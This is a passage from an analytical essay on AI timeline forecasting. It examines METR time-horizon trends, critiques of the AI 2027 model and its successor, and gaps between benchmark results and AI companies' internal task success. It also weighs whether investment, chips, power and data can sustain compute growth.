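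They still disagree about whether long tasks get easier to master. titotal thinks an amateur with tutorials can do many week-long jobs, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. This seems a serious objection to the skills argument, because even if planning skills generalize well, an AI still has to learn them from examples.

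titotal also doubts that any horizon could be infinite. A task that takes a person a thousand years is already hard to imagine. Lifland answers that the AI doesn't have to solve problems of unlimited difficulty, only whatever people could solve in the time. He imagines human programmers sped up a hundredfold. If one attempt at a task has a 2 percent chance of success and the programmers can recognize a correct solution, a hundred independent attempts succeed 87 percent of the time. He admits that success might still fall below 80 percent on long enough tasks, in which case the horizon would be finite.

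Another criticism is that the date at which the curve reaches infinity depends only on T₀ and α, so an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This addresses the nanosecond case, but the date still depends on two numbers that are hard to estimate. The original model fixed α at 10 percent, with no uncertainty. Lifland added a range for it in an update shortly before titotal's critique.

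The most damaging criticism was that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its normal speed. The forecasters themselves believed that AI tools had sped up research by only 3 to 30 percent since then. The cause was a bug. The model was supposed to interpolate between speed-ups of 10 percent and 750 percent, which gives about 87 percent halfway, or 1.87 times normal speed. The code instead interpolated between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, which gives 3.06 times normal speed halfway. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. It also made the steepening curve match past horizons better and the exponential match them worse. The forecasters called the better match partly luck, since they hadn't compared the model with past data before publishing it.

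Some of the other complaints were about presentation. A widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s predicted time horizons did not come from the model, and its caption said that each doubling got 15 percent easier instead of 10. The forecasters apologized and later found a bug in the graph. They also conceded that fitting a sigmoid to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, served no purpose in their second method, because they then entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the top human level. When titotal fitted a sigmoid to the same scores without restrictions, the ceiling was barely above the latest result, so AI would never reach the top human level. titotal concluded that nobody can locate a sigmoid's ceiling until growth has clearly begun to slow.

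Finally, titotal argued that the model had too many parameters for METR's 11 data points. Even three parameters allow very different forecasts. titotal fitted the steepening curve and a gentler one, whose exponent is a quadratic function of time, and the two were almost indistinguishable over the years with data. By 2030, the steepening curve reaches an infinite time horizon, while the gentler one reaches a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, but did not endorse any of them.

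| Curve for the 80% horizon | Reaches six weeks | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s steepening curve, with Jurkovic's values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadratic exponent | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of ten hours | Never | Never |

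The forecasters said they agreed with this part and liked it. They defended their extra parameters, saying that without them they would have had to adjust for the same factors by intuition, which would be less transparent. Events have since ruled out the first two curves. Astra's horizon is about one working week, probably at 50 percent reliability. The other four curves are still possible.

Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date in Lifland's version of the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. But after the exchange, mainly because of the argument from infinite horizons, the forecasters thought they had given steepening too little weight.

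### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which has no RE-Bench component and uses the Automated Coder as its coding milestone. In this model the time horizon depends on effective compute, not directly on the date. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before, where d is the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If effective compute grows steadily, the horizon grows exponentially when d is 1, faster than exponentially when d is below 1, and slower than exponentially when d is above 1. The forecasters' median estimate of d before release was 0.92. Users can also add a gap, which is the extra effective compute needed to get from the required horizon to an Automated Coder.

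Making the horizon depend on effective compute is an improvement, because the horizon can then grow faster or slower as spending and research change. But d has much the same role as the 10 percent in the old model. Suppose the horizon has to grow from one hour to about eight working years, which is 14 doublings, and the first doubling takes four months. If effective compute grows steadily, this takes 34 months when d is 0.92, 56 months when d is 1, and 78 months when d is 1.05. If growth in effective compute slows down after a few years, the later dates become much later still.

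Kwa notes in a January 2026 post for METR that changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what its value should be.

### Can METR's data settle the question?

The most direct test is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026). It reanalysed METR's results up to GPT-5.2 with item response theory, a method examiners use to estimate students' ability and question difficulty at the same time. METR treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard, but Moss let their difficulty vary. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time, and all four fitted about equally well. The table gives Moss's average date for the 50% horizon to reach each level, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

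| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (an exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

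Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours rather than the 167 hours of a working month, which would explain why these dates are later than those in the previous section. Moss associates the 125-year level with the Automated Coder.

For the three shapes that keep rising, the average dates differ by ten months at the first level and two and a half years at the second. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. The power law could have curved either way, and the fitted curve steepened. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown, but the saturating curve fitted just as well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, so METR's results contain almost no information about it. At the suggestion of a commenter from METR,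 Moss added the older results, which go back to GPT-2, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

The shape of the curve is hard to judge partly because there are so few tasks at the relevant lengths. The blogger shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 59 minutes, solved about 60 percent of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the model's developer may have deliberately avoided training it in cybersecurity. With so few tasks, a few extra successes by successive models can look like a bend in the curve.

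shash42 also suspected that METR's logistic fit produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other ways of fitting success rates also give an exponential trend, and shash42 largely accepted this. The employee's explanation is that METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. A steady rise in scores then becomes an exponential rise in horizons. Another commenter gave an example: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent overall, GPT-5 scored 70 and OpenAI's o3 scored 66, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. So whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale, and someone who plots raw scores will see nothing dramatic.

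### Is the recent speed-up real?

The horizon in METR's own series has doubled faster since 2024, which is evidence that the curve is steepening. To test how far its newest estimates depend on its methods, METR fitted Opus 4.6's success rates in about a dozen reasonable ways, and the resulting 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives gave a lower figure than METR's own curve, by up to 35% for recent models.

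Errors in task lengths also make the strongest models look better than they are, because the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and projecting backwards to what they would be with no noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models from before Opus 4.5. It is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction.

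These adjustments flatten the recent part of the curve because they lower the newest horizons and don't change older ones. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about every 102 days. If the end point is lowered to 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time becomes 121 days. That is still much faster than the 196 to 207 days of the series since 2019, so noise of this size can explain some of the speed-up but not most of it. A systematic error could explain more. Kwa reports that his METR colleague Tom Cunningham warned that most of the longer tasks have only estimates of human completion times, not measurements. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

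Even a real speed-up would not show that the curve is steepening. titotal pointed out that a single change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time would fit the same data. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need to see the doubling time keep shrinking.

### Are longer tasks harder by the same amount?

Fithian and Drew Nguyen (October 2026) examined another assumption, that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length, and found that it rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. This is why they found the step from 3 to 30 minutes so easy for AI. Allowing for this flat stretch improved predictions for tasks they had left out of the fit.

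Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their estimates of ability to match METR's chart, the two series almost coincided. So the chart's straight line may show a steady rise in general ability more accurately than it shows the length of task an AI can do.

This matters for the AI Futures Model, whose factor d describes how the difficulty of a doubling changes as tasks get longer. If ability rises steadily with each order of magnitude of effective compute, a constant slope means that d is close to 1. Fithian and Nguyen found a roughly constant slope for tasks longer than 30 minutes, so their result doesn't suggest that doublings get steadily easier with length.

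But the tasks they analysed take at most 30 hours, and Lifland expects the curve to steepen mainly for tasks that take weeks to months. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the pattern should continue beyond the tasks METR has measured. The time horizon could shoot up with only a modest gain in ability if difficulty levels off again for month-long tasks, or stall while ability keeps growing if difficulty rises more sharply. METR's longer tasks of November 2026 may start to show which is right, but there will be little evidence about month-long tasks until some AI systems can do them.

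## Do the measured quantities track real work?

The time horizon could keep doubling on schedule for years without an Automated Coder arriving if METR's tasks differ too much from the work an Automated Coder would have to do. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability its users care about. For example, a learner driver's scores on a fair written exam can rise every week without the learner getting any better at driving. More tasks and better curve fitting make a time horizon more precise, but don't make it a valid measure of the ability to do an Automated Coder's work.

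### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa's January 2026 post for METR lists many of the measure's limitations. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified, and require no knowledge of a large existing codebase. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues, but METR had no tasks in which the AI exchanges messages with a person, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean. An AI with that horizon might be able to replace an employee who works for three years with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the work without the manager.

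Kwa also worries about automatic scoring. If a program can score a task, an AI company can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at work that is easiest to test. To avoid overestimating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for training, which is hard.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR's researchers found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often do a 50-minute coding task but almost none of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, many of which take a person a few minutes. Even within software, length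 doesn't always predict success. A job's price should be a decent guide to the hours involved, but OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, and Kwa doesn't know why.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a more direct test of judgement. Researchers obtained the main questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers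 knew that an AI had written them. Still, the agents failed mainly at choosing and revising a plan, and tasks with fixed instructions and a fixed scoring rule hardly test that skill.

### Is length a sensible scale of difficulty?

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) questions the concept of a time horizon and compares extrapolating from METR's tasks to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. It also doesn't seem helpful to describe Isaac Newton's productivity as a long time horizon. The essay adds that problems with automatic tests are probably easier than most, because somebody already knows exactly what a solution must look like. Many of the problems that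 matter most for transformative AI lack such a test.

Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that scaling laws have no deep justification either, yet models have gained a very wide range of useful abilities as their error at predicting text has fallen. Another thought that people and AI systems have different bottlenecks, so a measure that fails to distinguish Newton from his neighbours could still distinguish one model from another. The author accepts that strange proxies sometimes predict well, as Raven's Matrices, a visual pattern test, does for people.

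These replies work better against the objection about concepts than against the one about automatic tests. A forecaster can use a regularity without understanding it, but a regularity found on scored tasks may not hold elsewhere. The commenters therefore separated how good AI is at real work from how fast it is improving. In METR's original paper, the trend was similar for messier and tidier tasks, so the rate of improvement might carry over to real work even if the level of performance does not. But METR had few very messy tasks, so this is weak evidence. Kwa is likewise more confident in the long-run rate than in any single model's horizon.

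### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that employees give them. In November 2026, Ramez Naam compared these data with horizons derived from benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He converted Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR-style 80% horizons by treating every five index points as one doubling of the horizon.

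| | 80% horizon on internal work | Benchmark-derived horizon is longer by | Implied benchmark-derived horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (adjusted) | 33× | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41× | About 6 hours |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

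Other signs of a gap come from Google. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some components. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* cites unnamed people who said that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. Google disputed that the model was underperforming, and another employee denied that it struggled with messy coding tasks.

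### Is the comparison like for like?

METR scores each attempt by a fixed rule. OpenAI's September report instead used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded at what a researcher asked, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It counted tasks as successes even if a person had intervened, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The headline figures in OpenAI's November report are for tasks that agents complete on their own, so the two reports' figures don't belong in one series.

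The human times may differ even more than the scoring. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled professionals who are new to the problem, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for such an expert, adjusting for that difference alone could shrink the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The difference would still matter to a forecaster, because an AI that replaces OpenAI's researchers has to replace experts who know the code.

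Unsolvable requests greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a logistic slope of 0.66, which fits OpenAI's October data, this cuts the measured horizon to about a third of what it would be if every request were solvable. Naam was right to adjust for such requests, but the result depends heavily on how many he assumes there are.

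The other side of the comparison is uncertain too, because Naam's benchmark-derived horizons are converted from an index rather than measured by METR. Naam describes Google's chart as very similar to OpenAI's, but any difference in how the two companies define a task or a success would change the 41-fold figure. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AI is much less reliable at real research work than benchmark scores suggest, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

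### Is the gap growing?

If real work lags behind benchmarks by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later by a fixed amount and the slope stays the same. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year, which at five points per doubling is one doubling every 4.3 months. The delay would therefore be a little under two years. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark trend no longer gives the date.

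Naam thinks it is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. The published success rates allow a rough check. OpenAI reports that from March to October they rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths were 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, then a logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two points for each month, gives these horizons.

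| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

Both would have grown about threefold if they had followed the benchmark trend. So the gap barely widened at 50 percent reliability and more than doubled at 80 percent. The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

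The 80 percent row is much weaker than the other. Both data points for each month lie below 50 percent, so the curve has to be extrapolated a long way to reach 80. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the October figure could be anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. It is also unclear why the agents improved so much on long tasks and so little in reliability. They may lack judgement, or a fixed share of requests may be too vague for anyone to complete, in which case the 80 percent horizon would stay short however capable the agents became.

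The mix of tasks may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates vary enough between kinds of work for this to matter. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. If researchers delegate more monitoring, the average success rate rises without any improvement in the agents, and if they delegate harder work as the agents improve, the average understates progress.

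On this evidence, a forecast that needs only 50 percent reliability may be off by a roughly constant delay. OpenAI's 50 percent horizon in October was about an eighteenth of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, a gap that would take about a year and a half to close at the benchmark pace. A forecast that requires 80 percent reliability is more doubtful, though seven months of data from one company are too little to be conclusive.

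### Which horizon would be enough?

Even with a valid measure, forecasters must choose a threshold to predict a date. In 2025 METR suggested that AI might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research. Astra's reported horizon is already in that range, but OpenAI still describes people as a core part of its research. Either that threshold was too low, or horizons on METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in research.

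The table shows how long it would take, from autumn 2026, for an 80% horizon to reach a working month, six weeks and ten years. *AI 2027*'s forecasters proposed the last two as thresholds for a superhuman coder. The first two columns of results use the benchmark pace of one doubling every 4.3 months, and the last column assumes, for illustration, that horizons on real work double only once a year.

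| 80% horizon required | From 9 hours, benchmark pace | From 16 minutes, benchmark pace | From 16 minutes, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 9.3 years |
| Six working weeks | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Ten working years | 4.0 years | 5.8 years | 16.2 years |

At the benchmark pace, the choice between six weeks and ten years shifts the forecast date about as much as a constant 33-fold gap does. A slower pace on real work would delay the forecast date far more than either.

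In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If an AI company keeps its engineers because they know which code is worth writing, an AI with a longer horizon on well-specified tasks may still not replace them.

How reliable a model must be for real work is equally uncertain. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do most tasks that take an hour. Part of the answer is that the one-hour horizon was measured at 50 percent reliability. According to the essay, the horizon was about 15 minutes at 80 percent, and many real tasks require 95 percent or more. If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and a logistic slope of 0.8, its horizon is about 7 hours at 80 percent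 reliability, one hour at 95 percent and under 20 minutes at 98 percent.

Kwa thinks that tasks where mistakes are serious or hard to detect are worth automating only at 98% reliability or higher. Where a quick test catches a bad result, an agent that fails half the time can try again, so the right reliability level depends on how hard the results are to check. Nobody can yet measure time horizons at the highest reliability levels. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

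### Coding uplift and revenue

Some measures of usefulness don't rely on task lengths. The definition of an Automated Coder is based on a trade, and OpenAI asked its researchers about a smaller one. When asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. In another internal poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These choices are hypothetical, but they suggest that an agent can be very valuable even with an unassisted 80% horizon of minutes, because researchers can supervise it and run several at once.

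The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings from August 2026, which gives May 2028. The next table changes one estimate at a time, using other values that the forecasters mention.

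| Change | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons, as the forecasters intended. The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement that falls between the survey and study results.

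The growth rate also comes largely from staff surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so estimated uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of deference to colleagues. The forecasters reason correctly that employees who always exaggerate by the same proportion don't distort the doubling time, but employees who grow more enthusiastic would make it look too short.

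Speeding up work also gets harder as the easy parts are automated. If AI did 80 percent of an engineer's present work instantly and none of the rest, the uplift would be 5. An uplift of 20 would leave at most 5 percent of the original working time. OpenAI's September report makes a similar point about research, where the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort. A rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 is therefore only limited evidence about the last few percent of the work, which may consist of the judgement and coordination that METR's tasks leave out.

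The forecasters' other new quantity is revenue. To extrapolate it, they must estimate how much a company would earn once its AI reached the milestone, then project when its revenue will reach that amount. Revenue is useful because customers pay for AI in real work, and companies can count it more carefully than uplift. But it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. A company could double its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many people, or keep its best coding system for its own staff and earn nothing from it directly.

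The AI Futures Project got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which its forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would be, because all three dates rely on the same model of how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters use each quantity only to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. Their overall median dates, which also reflect how much weight each forecaster gives the three methods, still range from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

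## Can the inputs keep growing?

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that effective compute will keep growing at about its recent pace. Much of that growth comes from companies spending several times as much each year on chips and the power to run them, and no budget can grow that fast for long. Of the objections to extending the trend, this one has the clearest mechanism, and it also implies roughly when growth would slow.

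According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, its current spending rate of $40 billion a year would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and over $2.5 trillion in late 2029.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole industry, whose investment in chips and data centres may reach $1 trillion in 2027. To keep total compute growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year even as chips get cheaper, and triple it if chips keep getting about 30 percent more cost-effective a year.

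| Year | Investment grows 70% a year, as it has recently | Doubles every year | Triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $4 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 2031 | $8.4 trillion | $16 trillion | $81 trillion |
| 2032 | $14 trillion | $32 trillion | $243 trillion |

A trillion dollars is about 3 percent of annual US economic output and almost 1 percent of the world's. Investment that doubled every year would match the present US economy by about 2032, and investment that tripled every year would exceed the present world economy by then. Epoch AI concludes that fourfold growth could continue only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster.

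AI companies could grow this fast because they started small within a large industry. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that when ChatGPT came out in 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch factories to AI chips. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it by mid-2029 and could then grow only as fast as the world total.

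Flat investment would slow the growth of total compute without stopping it, because the installed chips would keep working and new ones would keep improving. If new capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year and chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, total compute would still grow by almost 80 percent in the first year of flat investment and by nearly 60 percent in the second.

### Money

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 to $740 billion over the full year. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of these four companies and Oracle, and found that investment was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash from operations by about 23 percent. On those trends, investment overtakes cash from operations around the third quarter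 of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the actual crossing to the second quarter.

Some big technology companies now invest more cash than they generate. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after investment in the third quarter of 2025, but fell $45.2 billion short a year later. Microsoft still had a surplus. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall about $163 billion short. That level of investment would be roughly 60 percent above the four companies' plans for 2026, though the bank may count a different group.

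Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and on shareholders, who are getting nervous. After Alphabet, Google's owner, reported its results in October 2026, its market value fell by nearly $500 billion in a day (The Business Times, *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026).

Lenders have been more willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, a project announced when the company's revenue was under $9 billion a year. Investors lent most of the money for the chips against Anthropic's promise to lease them for five years, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of any loss. They lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75. Epoch AI concludes that financing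 is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This is good evidence for the next year or two, but fourfold growth would soon require Anthropic to find hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Guarantees also expose suppliers to losses on the same investments, so a disappointment could make many of them cut back at once.

### Chips and electricity

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

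Supply is tight in places. Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google in a single quarter of 2026.

Bigger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus site in 122 days, but Epoch AI gives one to three years for a very large data centre, and four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion site. If each tenfold increase in size takes a company two years, the size of its data centres grows about 3.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold if it takes four. The company can start the next site before finishing the last, but then it has to commit the money before it knows whether the smaller site was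 worth building.

Electricity may be the harder limit. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Five more years at that rate would take it to about 460 gigawatts. All the AI computing in the world drew only tens of gigawatts in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to an Epoch AI projection reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The researchers thought companies would probably find the chips and the money but might run short of power by then.

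In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, given the limits on power, chip production and data, and the delays inside very large training runs. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be technically feasible by then, with power and chip production as the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported. This is 400 times the compute xAI used for Grok 4. If the size of the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029. With fourfold growth, it would get there in late 2029.

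If methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, such a run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is a thousand times Cotra's typical figure for a brain-sized network with a short horizon, but about a ten-thousandth of her figure for one with a long horizon. A forecaster who thinks the long horizon is right can't expect physical compute to close the gap this decade.

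Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an update from September 2025, still describes continued growth to 2030 as feasible and likely. But companies must also be willing to pay for it, and the 2026 cash-flow figures make that less certain.

### Training data

Training data can grow more slowly than compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, developers make the best use of extra compute by enlarging the network and its training text in equal proportion. Four times the compute needs only twice the text, and the 400-fold increase over Grok 4 needs about 20 times as much. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI treated data scarcity as a possible constraint but ranked it behind power and chips. In its 2025 update, it expected data to keep pace until 2030.

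When Meta trained Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, the gain in time horizon shrank somewhat at the largest size. Reinforcement learning eases the limit set by the supply of text for work that a program can score, because developers can produce the problems themselves.

### What would slower compute growth do to time horizons?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the objection into a forecast. They start from the idea that a model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute:

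horizon = F(A × C).

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is an unknown smooth function. Next, they assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth at λ/β times E's growth rate. If A grew more slowly than that, the right-hand side would rise and A's growth would speed up, and the reverse would happen if A grew faster.

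Finally, they assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute,

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. These are rates on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold growth. If compute growth halves in this sense, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

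To test whether ε is constant, the researchers did as Ho and colleagues had done and compared models of different sizes within the same family, in this case Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over four orders of magnitude. The fit improved once they allowed for the fixed training text. But they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they don't consider two families decisive.

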